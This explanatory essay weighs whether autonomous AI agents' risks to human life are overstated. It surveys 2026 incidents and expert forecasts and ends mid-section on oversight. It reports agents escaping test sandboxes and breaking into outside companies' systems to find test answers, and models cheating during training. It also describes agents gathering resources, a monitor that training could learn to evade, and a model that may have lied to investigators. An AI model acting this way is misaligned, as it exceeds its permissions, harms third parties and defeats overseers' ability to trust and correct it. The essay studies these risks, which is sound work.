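# Are the risks that autonomous AI agents pose to human lives overstated or understated?

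## What the question means and why it became urgent in 2026

AI agents are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little human input, using tools such as a web browser, code or other software. In the summer of 2026, several of the most capable agents broke into the computers of outside organisations while developers were testing the agents' hacking skills. The best-known break-in hurt no one, but it drew the public into a dispute among specialists over how likely such systems are to kill people, how many they might kill, and whether warnings overstate or understate the danger. Experts' estimates differ by a factor of a hundred or more.

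That gap is partly real disagreement and partly people using the same words while thinking of different machines, death tolls and years.

### Agents, chatbots and autonomy

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 100 experts, defines an agent as a system that can adapt to a complex task, use tools, act on its surroundings and hand work to other agents, all with little or no oversight. By contrast, a chatbot produces text, and a person decides what to do with it.

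A chatbot can write a weekly shopping list for a family whose child has a peanut allergy. An agent can also open the supermarket's website, fill the basket, pick a substitute for a sauce that is out of stock, pay with a stored card and book the delivery. If the chatbot lists a sauce with peanuts in it, a parent may well spot the mistake in the shop, but a sauce the agent has ordered arrives in a bag with thirty other items, where it is easier to miss.

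Autonomy is how far an agent acts without a person approving its steps. The shopping agent has little autonomy if it must show the basket and wait for approval, and much more if the parents tell it to keep the kitchen stocked and then stop checking. People therefore partly choose how much autonomy a system has and what it can reach. Bengio and colleagues identify three features of an agent's working environment that affect how much damage it could do: the importance of the systems around it, the resources and channels it has, and what its operators permit it to do. The same model poses a different risk with no internet connection and a reviewer at every step than it does with the passwords to a power company.

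### Three routes to harm

Misuse means deliberately directing an AI system to cause harm. In the kitchen example, a poisoner would have the agent order the food the child cannot eat. Specialists worry about misuse involving biological weapons and attacks on infrastructure.

Accidents, or careless deployment, can happen without bad intent. For example, the parents may not have mentioned the allergy, or they may have given the job to an agent that misreads one label in fifty.

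The third route is misaligned action, in which a system pursues aims or uses methods that its developers and users did not intend. Suppose the agent has clear instructions to check every label and confirm that it has done so, but it confirms without checking because confirmations earned it a good score in training. Bengio and colleagues describe a real and harmless case from a video game. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot, because it had learned a different goal from the one they intended.

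Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct, stop or contain AI systems. Misalignment is the cause that researchers discuss most, but a person could also set a system loose on purpose. Bengio and colleagues keep the term for cases where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. They say it would require sufficient capability, a propensity to use that capability harmfully, and a setting that gives the system the chance to do so. Press usage is looser. *AI industry debate*, a September 2026 explainer in The Korea Times, uses "goes rogue" for any agent that acts beyond its assigned task. Agents did that several times in the summer of 2026, but nothing that happened that summer meets Bengio and colleagues' definition of loss of control.

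Popular accounts also sort the routes differently, and they tend to leave out accidents. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* lists two paths, people weaponising AI and people losing control of it, and a hospital that installs a bad system doesn't clearly fit either. The Straits Times' *Are we losing control of AI?* lists three, but the second is an AI that follows an instruction literally and defeats the instruction's purpose, which many researchers would already call misalignment.

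Real events can fit two routes at once. In the July break-in, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was running its models with reduced safeguards in a test environment that turned out to have a security flaw. The models then attacked a company that nobody had asked them to attack. Arun Sundararajan, a professor at New York University whom Max Zahn interviewed for ABC News' *'A concern to all'* (2026), said the models did as instructed and the sandbox, the closed computing environment in which a system is tested, was not secure enough. OpenAI itself called the models' actions misaligned with the tasks it had set. The label matters because it affects whether the remedy is to make sandboxes more secure or to train models differently.

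### Four scales of harm

"Deadly" covers a range too wide for one argument. Four scales are useful:

- Single deaths, where an incident kills one person or a handful. Enough such incidents can add up to more deaths than a disaster, as road accidents do.
- An event that kills 50 or more people, about the toll of a bad ferry sinking.
- A global catastrophe, which the main forecasting studies define as the death of more than 10% of the people alive within a five-year period. With a world population above eight billion, that means more than 800 million dead.
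- Extinction, the death of everyone.

The third scale is about sixteen million times as large as the second, so evidence that is strong at one scale can be nearly useless at the next. An agent that can shut down a hospital's network could plausibly kill dozens of patients, but that alone is weak evidence about whether any agent could kill 800 million people. Likewise, showing that extinction is very unlikely does not show that agents will never kill fifty people in an afternoon.

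The best-known shorthand in the debate, p(doom), blurs these scales. It is a person's stated probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable disaster. Axios noted that some people mean literal extinction, while others count the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. Newspapers print such estimates side by side, even though they refer to different outcomes. For example, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has given a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", according to The Straits Times. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave a figure for AI killing all humans.

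### Overstated by whom, and compared with what

Bengio and colleagues define risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. Calling a risk overstated means that someone's estimate of that combination is higher than a better estimate would be. The claim is incomplete until the reader knows whose estimate is supposedly too high and which estimate is supposedly better.

Suppose, for illustration, that careful specialists correctly put the chance that agents cause an event killing 50 or more people in the next five years at 5%. A newspaper that tells its readers to expect such a disaster overstates the risk, while at the same time a parliament that has made nobody responsible for preventing one understates it by behaving as if the chance were zero.

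Some of the real complaints are compatible in this way, even though the people making them may disagree about a good deal. Sauvik Das, who studies AI and cybersecurity at Carnegie Mellon University, criticized the press in ABC News' *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026), saying that existential risk gets media hype out of proportion to its likelihood. Amodei criticized lawmakers in his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), comparing political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello.

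Other complaints do contradict each other. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September, wrote that executives and senior researchers soften their phrasing for the press and voice more fear in private, as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Critics of the industry have long held the opposite, that its leaders exaggerate the danger to advertise the power of their products or to win regulation that suits them. Each claim may be true of some executives, but both cannot be true of the same public statement.

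Nobody has a measured value that could settle these disputes. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI research, has given his own probability, but Axios reported that he called all such estimates wild guesses. In practice, people who call a risk "overstated" usually mean that the estimate is higher than their own, so it is useful to examine why theirs is lower.

### Today's agents and the next ones

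Many people who seem to disagree about these risks have different systems in mind. In August, Sundararajan said the break-ins were a cause for concern, though not of a science-fiction kind. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) granted that the July incident did minimal economic damage. He feared a group of agents with the same faults and greater abilities, which he thought might exist in six to twelve months. The two views are compatible because Sundararajan was talking about the agents of summer 2026 and Amodei was talking about their successors.

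Any claim about what agents cannot do needs a date, because their abilities are changing quickly. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that agents could reliably finish some coding tasks that take a programmer about half an hour, that they failed on longer ones, and that current systems could not bring about a loss of control. They added that the length of task agents could handle alone had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By July, agents at OpenAI were sustaining an intrusion for days. Yet in September both Axios and The Korea Times cited the February finding about loss of control as a description of present systems. The finding may still have been true in its strict sense, because people did detect and stop the July intrusion. But it was a judgement on the previous winter's models, and OpenAI had by then written in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026)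 that the abilities of today's models make loss-of-control incidents possible.

### The debate of 2026

On 16 July Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its infrastructure. Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible. During an internal test of hacking ability, they had got onto the internet and into Hugging Face's production database to find the test answers. OpenAI called it an unprecedented cyber incident. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the day before that announcement, OpenAI had described a separate escape, in which an unreleased model got out of its sandbox and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub.

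Other developers went back through their own records. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, also reported an incident. It counted 19 cases of unsanctioned action on the live internet in 122 test attempts and knew of no real-world harm, as quoted by the programmer and blogger Willison (2026). The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, had not told them explicitly what they must not do there. A day later, Meta reported a break-in by one of its models. ABC News pointed out that only OpenAI's case involved an escape from a closed test; in the others, testers had given the models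 internet access, deliberately or by mistake.

People inside the industry were the first to react to the disclosures. By the end of July, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies had signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic (Fortune, 2026). On 26 August OpenAI published its full account of the July incident, which it called a "warning shot". On the same day, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, for which they had spent six days on OpenAI's premises.

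The wider public joined the debate in September. On the 8th Coxon, who had previously worked at OpenAI, announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". His posts had drawn more than 170 million views by 14 September, according to The Straits Times. Fortune counted his resignation as at least the fifth notable exit or mass statement over safety since 2023. This time, senior people still at Anthropic publicly agreed with him. Hubinger wrote that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%.

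In his essay of 12 September, Amodei called for AI companies to increase their models' capabilities more slowly, though not to stop training models. He set out three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, common limits among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to reach agreement with authoritarian governments. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made similar proposals. President Trump attacked the idea on 14 September and said that only China was happy about the alarm. In Congress, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran had introduced a bill that would require developers to keep the ability to switch their models off, while Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar proposed a legal pause on advanced development until a federal regulator had set safety limits.

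Commentators argued about the warnings as much as about the technology. Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes about technology, criticized Anthropic in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. He recalled hearing in 2023 of a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that runaway self-improvement was months away, and he found the agreement of Coxon's colleagues more shocking than the resignation. Among the analysts ABC News interviewed that week, Krystal Jackson of the Institute for Security and Technology thought the public was right to sense danger and warned that the next group of agents might attack hospitals. Peter Slattery of MIT gave the catastrophic scenario some credence but doubted that anyone knew how feasible runaway self-improvement was. Das thought the coverage made catastrophe seem more likely than it was. The analysts differed sharply on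 the chance of catastrophe, but all accepted that AI could do substantial harm of some kind.

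## What experts say when asked how likely deadly harm is

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* contains the fullest recent forecasts of deadly harm. It covers the ninth wave of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which answers a new set of questions in each wave. The panel includes AI experts, members of the general public, and superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of high accuracy on short-range questions. The ninth wave ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, ending five weeks before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. The institute reports medians, meaning that half of a group gave a higher number and half a lower one.

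### Fifty deaths or $100 billion

The panel estimated the chance that, before the end of 2050, an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. The median expert said 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. The public thinks harm of this kind is less likely than experts and practised forecasters do, though complaints about media hype would suggest the opposite.

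Experts and superforecasters also agreed that, if such an event ever happens, there is a 50% chance it comes by 2035 and a 25% chance it comes by 2031. Multiplying these medians by the experts' median probability that it ever happens gives a crude estimate of about 31% by 2035 and 16% by 2031.

Because the question asks about deaths or economic damage, a cyberattack that destroyed $100 billion and hurt nobody would count. The median expert's estimate for fifty deaths is therefore at most 62%, and could be much lower.

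The Forecasting Research Institute found that the causes people most often had in mind were cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Autonomous or AI-assisted military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and deliberate weaponisation by people. Most of these could happen without an agent that has aims of its own. For example, a control system could cause deaths by misreading the load on a power grid during a heatwave.

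The figures from a second large panel look much more alarming. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Valiaveedu and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts see a summary of the group's answers and can then revise their own. The 272 experts put the chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030 at 10% or more for 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk. They put it at 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons development, according to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026).

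"Catastrophic" here means more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation. MIT FutureTech, which published the severity scale, told the experts to score each risk by its worst type of harm, and a total surveillance state was enough to reach the top level. LEAP used the same $100 billion threshold, and its experts' forecasts imply a probability of about 16% by 2031, so the two panels may be fairly close on large financial losses, but neither figure separates deaths from other harms.

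### The death of a tenth of humanity

LEAP also asked about a global catastrophe caused by AI, with the usual threshold of 10% of people dead. The answers depended heavily on how fast AI advances, so the institute described two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

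The median expert put the chance of catastrophe in the slow world at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100, and in the rapid world at 1%, 5% and 10%. The Forecasting Research Institute calls this a roughly fivefold increase, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but the increase for 2030 is more than twelvefold. Each estimate assumes one of the two worlds, so an overall forecast would depend on how likely the rapid world is and would fall somewhere between the two sets.

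In their written explanations, both optimists and pessimists said that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves governments and societies less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller events to frighten governments into adopting protective rules long before that.

The panel also estimated the chance of a catastrophe from any cause, including pandemics and nuclear war. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert put that chance at 15% by 2100, compared with 10% for a catastrophe caused by AI. The institute also calculated AI's share of the total risk in each person's estimates. The median expert's share was about two-thirds if progress is rapid and about 30% if it is slow. Those who gave AI a large share argued that it is becoming so entangled with every other danger that a catastrophe without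 it is hard to imagine. Others disagreed and considered the older threats large in their own right.

The institute asked much the same question earlier, in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, presented in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The 169 forecasters, a mix of superforecasters and subject specialists, made predictions, argued with one another and could revise their predictions. The superforecasters' median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100, on the same definition, was 2.13%, and the AI specialists' was 12%. For 2030 the medians were 0.01% and 0.35%.

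The tournament also asked about extinction, which it defined as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, and the specialists' was 3%. Both groups therefore thought humanity would be much more likely than not to survive an AI catastrophe.

The tournament took place before the release of ChatGPT, and its questions did not specify slow or rapid AI progress. The specialists' 12% in 2022 and the LEAP experts' 2% to 10% in 2026 don't show that concern fell, because different people were answering under different conditions. The tournament is best treated as history, but it still shows that two groups answering identical questions gave estimates nearly six times apart for 2100 and 35 times apart for 2030.

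### Extinction or permanent disempowerment

The most quoted number in the debate comes from a survey that asked yet another question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023, all of whom had published in one of six leading venues in the previous year. It asked how likely AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and the median answer was 5%.

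Newspapers often shorten this to a 5% chance that AI kills everyone. But disempowerment could leave everyone alive but without a say in the future, and the survey did not ask people to split their estimate between extinction and disempowerment. The question also gave no time frame.

The mean was 16.2%, more than three times the median, because a minority of very high answers pulled it up. If five people answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 60%, their median is 5% and their mean is 15.6%. Both figures are correct, but a journalist can choose between them to make the risk sound more or less frightening.

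Grace and colleagues wrote three versions of the question and assigned them to respondents at random. Adding a deadline of 100 years left the median at 5%. Asking specifically about human inability to control advanced AI raised it to 10%, although that is a narrower event and should, if anything, be less likely. The wording clearly affected the answers. Across the three versions, 41% to 51% of respondents gave a probability of 10% or more.

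Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the survey after reading it. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports his complaint that many of the questions start from a doomer's perspective. Only 15% of the researchers contacted replied, so other critics suspect that those who were worried were more likely to respond.

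The *FAQ* from AI Impacts, which ran the survey, answers the suspicion about who replied fairly well. The invitation did not mention risk, and respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also had a median of 5%. But this doesn't resolve Dietterich's point, which was about the questions. Someone who has never considered human extinction by AI may well respond to a survey question about its probability with a small round number like 5%, for lack of a better answer.

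AI researchers' views may have changed since then. The same *FAQ* lists results from a 2024 round as coming soon. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, the commentator Richard Hanania reproduced figures from a December 2024 survey of researchers. The median estimate of the chance of extinction or extreme disempowerment was 10%, with a quarter of answers at 1% or below and a quarter at 25% or above. Hanania does not name the survey, but if it is the 2024 round, the median doubled in about a year.

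Other groups have given very different answers to nearly the same question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a public event at Harvard University gave a median of around 50% before the discussion. People who attend an event about AI and extinction are presumably more worried than average, and the paper attributes much of the gap to self-selection. The organisers had also changed the wording slightly, and AI had advanced in the two years between the surveys.

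Estimates from people who work on these risks professionally fell between the two. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in that field, asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25%, the mean was 34%, and the range was 5% to 95%. The question did not mention AI, though the attendees were mostly concerned with AI. One attendee put extinction itself below 10% but considered permanent disempowerment a significant possibility, so much of a combined estimate can come from futures in which people survive.

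This group is self-selected, since hardly anyone builds a career on preventing a disaster they think is impossible. They may still be right, but their median describes the views of their own field and can't be used as an estimate of what AI researchers as a whole think.

Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, a Swedish news report, describes a survey in which a newspaper asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts in November 2026 how likely human extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of human control over the future, was before 2050. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers University in Gothenburg gave the highest answers, between 60% and 80%. Others thought the risk was low and the evidence for a catastrophe very weak. A third group declined to give an estimate because too little is known, and most surveys leave such respondents out of the published median.

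For comparison, an updated version of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that, as of March 2026, users of Metaculus, a public forecasting site, put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 from any cause at 5% on average. AI accounts for about three of those five percentage points.

### What researchers worry about unprompted

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), a University College London survey, asked the open-ended question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" rather than asking for probabilities. Only 3.4% of the 3,718 answers concerned existential risk. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), other misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%).

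Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that its survey suggested they were not. That conclusion is somewhat too strong, because the survey asked for only one worry. A researcher who gave extinction a 5% chance, the median answer in 2023, could still worry more about fraud, which is already happening, and so be among the 96.6% in London who wrote about something else.

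The categories also split up related fears. Alignment and control accounted for 4.0% of answers, advanced AI for 2.0% and human disempowerment for 1.0%. Together with existential risk, these come to at most 10.4%, because the coders could put one answer in several categories. That is a small minority, but about as many people named malicious use, the most common worry.

The two survey teams have criticised each other's methods. O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking researchers for the probability of extinction treats them as if they had special knowledge of the future and hides their uncertainty. AI Impacts replies that O'Donovan's team got a response rate of only 4%. The team's paper reports 7.6%, but that figure includes everyone who started the questionnaire. The final analysis used 4,260 responses, about 4% of the 99,516 people invited. Neither survey got responses from a majority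 of the researchers it contacted.

The London team also collected its answers earlier than the publication date suggests, in June and July 2024, two years before the break-ins. A much smaller and more recent poll is less reassuring. In October 2026 the publication Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report on the results, 30.4% found it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33.3% found it somewhat plausible. Even so, most of them placed the main dangers in how people would use AI. Someone can also find an outcome very plausible and still think it will probably not happen.

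### What individuals have said

The *International AI Safety Report* judged in February that AI systems could not then cause a loss of control. Axios lists what would have to change, including much better long-term planning, greater skill at hiding actions and evading oversight, access to real-world systems and resistance to being switched off. By the summer, agents had moved partway toward meeting these conditions. Yet Hubinger, while backing Coxon's warning in September, also said that "the risk from present models is low", as quoted in Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*.

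Hubinger's estimate for later systems is unusually specific: a more than 10% chance of human extinction within the next decade, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Hinton, who had earlier put the chance of a catastrophe at 10% to 20%, told the BBC that same week that a 10% chance of AI killing all humans within ten years did not seem unreasonable, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

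Dario Amodei's often quoted 10% to 25% covers much more than his colleague Hubinger's estimate, so the two are not directly comparable. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes an interview in which Amodei estimated the chance that something goes catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation. He combined failures of the model itself with harm by people, organisations and states. A war that one government wins with AI might qualify, even if most people survived.

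The estimates from the remaining well-known figures come with less detail. Axios gives Elon Musk's p(doom) as about 20%, while *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of the field, gives 10% to 30%. Neither specifies an event or a date. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI who now runs a start-up, has the lowest estimate in the survey's list, at less than 0.01%, and has called doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. The AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has the highest, at 99.9% in the survey and 99.99% in Axios. The first figure leaves a 1 in 1,000 chance of a good outcome, and the second leaves 1 in 10,000.

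### The figures side by side

The table below is ordered roughly from smaller events to larger ones, with the loosely defined estimates at the end. Group figures are medians unless otherwise noted.

| Event | Deadline | Who answered, and when | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-driven event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2050 | LEAP panel, May–June 2026 | Experts 62%; superforecasters 70%; public 35% |
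| A million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable non-lethal harm, from AI's dangerous capabilities | 2030 | 272 experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues, published June 2026 | 21.5% |
| AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people, if progress is slow | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | LEAP experts, May–June 2026 | 0.08% / 1% / 2% |
| The same, if progress is rapid | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | LEAP experts, May–June 2026 | 1% / 5% / 10% |
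| The same, with no condition on progress | 2100 | Persuasion tournament, 2022 | Superforecasters 2.13%; AI specialists 12% |
| Extinction through AI, with fewer than 5,000 survivors | 2100 | Persuasion tournament, 2022 | Superforecasters 0.38%; AI specialists 3% |
| Extinction or near-extinction through AI | 2100 | Metaculus users, March 2026 | About 3 percentage points of a 5% total (mean) |
| Extinction or permanent disempowerment through AI | None | 1,321 researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 5% (mean 16.2%) |
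| The same, through inability to control AI | None | 661 other researchers in that survey | 10% (mean 19.4%) |
| The same, through AI advances generally | 100 years | 655 other researchers in that survey | 5% (mean 14.4%) |
| Nearly the same question | None | Audience at a Harvard event | About 50% |
| Extinction or permanent disempowerment, from any cause | 2100 | 59 attendees of a safety summit, February 2026 | 25% (mean 34%) |
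| AI kills all humans | About 2036 | Hubinger, September 2026 | Over 10% |
| AI kills all humans | About 2036 | Hinton, September 2026 | 10% "not an unreasonable estimate" |
| Something goes catastrophically wrong for civilisation, misuse included | None | Amodei | 10–25% |
| "Doom", undefined | None | Musk; LeCun; Yampolskiy | About 20%; under 0.01%; 99.9% or more |

The 3.4% figure from University College London is missing because it measures a share of people rather than how likely they think extinction is.

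Much of the spread in estimates comes from differences in the questions. The clearest evidence is in LEAP, where the median expert's answers range from 62% to 0.08% within a single questionnaire. The panel is the same, so this 775-fold difference comes entirely from changes in the size of the event, the deadline and the assumed pace of progress. Moving the deadline from 2030 to 2100 alone multiplies the slow-progress figure by 25. So when a newspaper reports 62% and 1% as a sign that experts are divided, both estimates may have come from the same person answering different questions.

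Estimates of losing control to AI also need to be distinguished from estimates of extinction, because an AI takeover need not kill everyone. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has guessed that if AIs did take over, about half of the people then alive would die on average, and that human extinction would be about 25% likely. On those numbers, a 40% chance of takeover implies a 10% chance of extinction by that route, so one researcher could quote 40% for takeover and another 10% for extinction without disagreeing.

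People still disagree when they answer the same question. The tournament's superforecasters and AI specialists gave probabilities of a catastrophe by 2100 that differed by a factor of nearly six, and individuals differed much more than the groups did. Excluding the few people who answered exactly zero, the middle 90% of estimates for extinction by 2100 ranged from less than one in a million to 37%.

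Hubinger's figure also conflicts with LEAP's, and different definitions don't explain the conflict. Hubinger gives a more than 10% chance that all humans will be killed by about 2036. Killing everyone within a decade would mean killing more than a tenth of humanity within some five-year period, which LEAP counts as a catastrophe. Yet LEAP's median expert gives that much broader event only a 5% chance by 2050, even with fourteen more years and an assumption of rapid progress.

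## The case that the danger is understated

AI agents have not yet killed people on a large scale, so anyone who gives an estimate as high as Hubinger's has to rely on an argument about where present trends lead. The argument has five premises:

- Agents are gaining ability quickly.
- Training that rewards results also rewards methods that nobody wanted.
- Almost any goal gives a capable system reasons to gain resources and resist shutdown.
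- Human oversight weakens as people hand over more work.
- Large-scale harm could therefore come before a clear warning.

Much of the support for the claims about ability and training comes from observation. The rest depends more heavily on extrapolation.

### Agents are gaining ability quickly

In June 2026 Amodei wrote that in four years AI models had gone from barely managing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. He thought another year or two of the same trend would probably produce a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". In his January essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he had pictured this as 50 million minds, each more capable than any Nobel laureate and able to think ten times as fast as a person. By September he thought progress had sped up drastically since about the summer, mainly because AI had become better at building the next generation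 of AI, which researchers call recursive self-improvement.

Amodei is extrapolating from the growth observed so far, and he accepts that it is not certain to continue. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has studied the problem for two decades, sees no reason for progress to stop at human level. MIRI's *The Problem* cites AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go from scratch and could beat any human after three days, and notes that transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner at the end of every game, which makes it much easier to practise than running a country or developing a drug.

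Greater intelligence also doesn't automatically bring greater power. Kraus (2025) raises this objection in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and MIRI president Nate Soares. Even a brilliant system might need years to invent new weapons. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that it would simulate what it could, extract far more from existing data than people do, and use its first experiments to build faster laboratories. Kraus accepts that this could greatly speed up research but doubts it would make the hardest inventions easy.

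### Training for results also teaches unwanted methods

A modern AI model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers, called weights, rather than from rules that engineers write line by line. A training program adjusts the weights until the model's outputs score well. If cheating scores as high as honest work, training strengthens the cheating too. Nobody can work out from the finished weights how the model will behave in every situation.

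Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, thinks a flawed test and the agents' training together helped to cause it. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face*, she explained that roughly 30–40% of the tasks in the hacking test were impossible by mistake, and that OpenAI had trained its agents to keep trying when a task looked impossible. She said an agent that lacked a tool it needed for a biology task also broke out of its test environment, so the problem may not be specific to hacking.

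One unwanted habit can also lead to others. Amodei describes an experiment in which Anthropic told Claude not to cheat, then trained it in real production environments where cheating was possible. Claude cheated, and afterwards behaved destructively in other ways, as if it had concluded that it was a bad person. Anthropic solved the problem simply by telling Claude that it was welcome to cheat, because this would help researchers find faults in the environments. Few people would have guessed this solution in advance.

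Some critics say that experiments like these entrap the model, because researchers design a situation that invites bad behaviour and then act surprised when they get it. Amodei replies that ordinary training may contain similar traps which developers recognise only afterwards. This is a good reply to the charge that the experiments are irrelevant, though it doesn't establish how many such traps there are.

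A larger disagreement is about whether developers can correct what training gets wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution, which favoured survival and reproduction but produced people who crave ice cream. Kraus points out that no engineer was watching evolution, ready to pause it, test the results and make changes. MIRI answers that when developers train against thoughts they consider dangerous, the training may only hide those thoughts from them.

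Cotra describes one way this could happen. Suppose agents cheat in 100 training runs and a monitor catches 90 of them. If the company deletes those 90 and continues training, the only cheating left in the data is the kind the monitor can't detect, and training rewards it. Cotra would rather remove the faulty tasks that reward cheating. Her example shows that a careless correction can make matters worse, but if her remedy works, the example also supports Kraus.

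It is therefore well established that training produces unwanted methods. Researchers can still only extrapolate about whether those methods would become lasting aims in much more capable systems.

### Most goals favour gaining resources and resisting shutdown

Suppose a charity tells an agent to raise as much money as possible over a year. The agent could write to more donors if it had more computing power, and buy more advertising if it had access to the charity's bank account. If the trustees switch it off in March, it will raise nothing after that, and if they tell it to cut costs instead of raising money, donations will probably fall. An agent that compared plans only by the money they raised would therefore prefer plans in which it gained resources and the trustees did not interfere, even if it had no fear of death or dislike of the trustees.

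The argument from instrumental goals, also known as instrumental convergence, is that very different final goals lead to the same intermediate ones. MIRI applies it to superintelligence, AI that substantially surpasses people in every capacity. By this argument, such a system would treat human attempts to stop it or change its goal as obstacles.

The argument assumes that the system judges its plans by a single outcome, looks far ahead and has no trained reluctance to defy people strong enough to override its goal. Amodei doubts that real models work this way, and in his January essay he called the argument a vague conceptual story mistaken for proof. Anthropic's research suggests that models learn many humanlike personas from their training text and that later training selects among them. Training can also teach a model how to do a task, so it doesn't have to work out its methods from the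 goal alone.

A reply in *On the Adolescence of Technology*, a LessWrong discussion, objects that Amodei was wrong to call single-minded pursuit of a goal a hidden assumption, because it is a carefully argued conclusion. MIRI argues that events keep disrupting plans, so a system can finish long, difficult tasks only if it returns to its goal after every setback. The chess program Stockfish does this without any feelings about winning. Today's models look more like Amodei's description, but companies are training them for longer and longer tasks. Still, an agent can persist at a task without disregarding everything else, just as a good builder finishes a house without stealing the bricks. MIRI has a strong case that capable agents will be persistent, but its case that they will be ruthless is weaker.

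Amodei worries that even models that aren't ruthless could threaten many people as they become more capable. Models develop many strange behaviours, some of which will be persistent and some destructive, and the danger comes from a behaviour that is both. For instance, a model might learn from science fiction that AIs are expected to rebel, or decide that it is in a video game whose aim is to eliminate the other players. He considers such a failure a real risk, though he doesn't think theory alone shows that it is inevitable or even probable. His argument is harder to refute than MIRI's, partly because he claims much less about how likely a disaster is.

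The July agents provide some early evidence. Cotra told the Dwarkesh Podcast that the agents were very interested in gaining general resources useful for all their projects. However, some of them risked or ended their own runs to help the others. That fits a shared goal better than an instinct for self-preservation, which the argument doesn't depend on. The agents apparently lacked permission to launch more agents during the days that Cotra studied, so nobody knows whether they would have.

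### Oversight weakens as people hand over work

Cotra and the other investigators could not read all the transcripts of the July attack themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's own models. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* quotes them as saying they could not rule out that the model had lied to them. They had noticed no lies, but were not confident that they would have noticed any.

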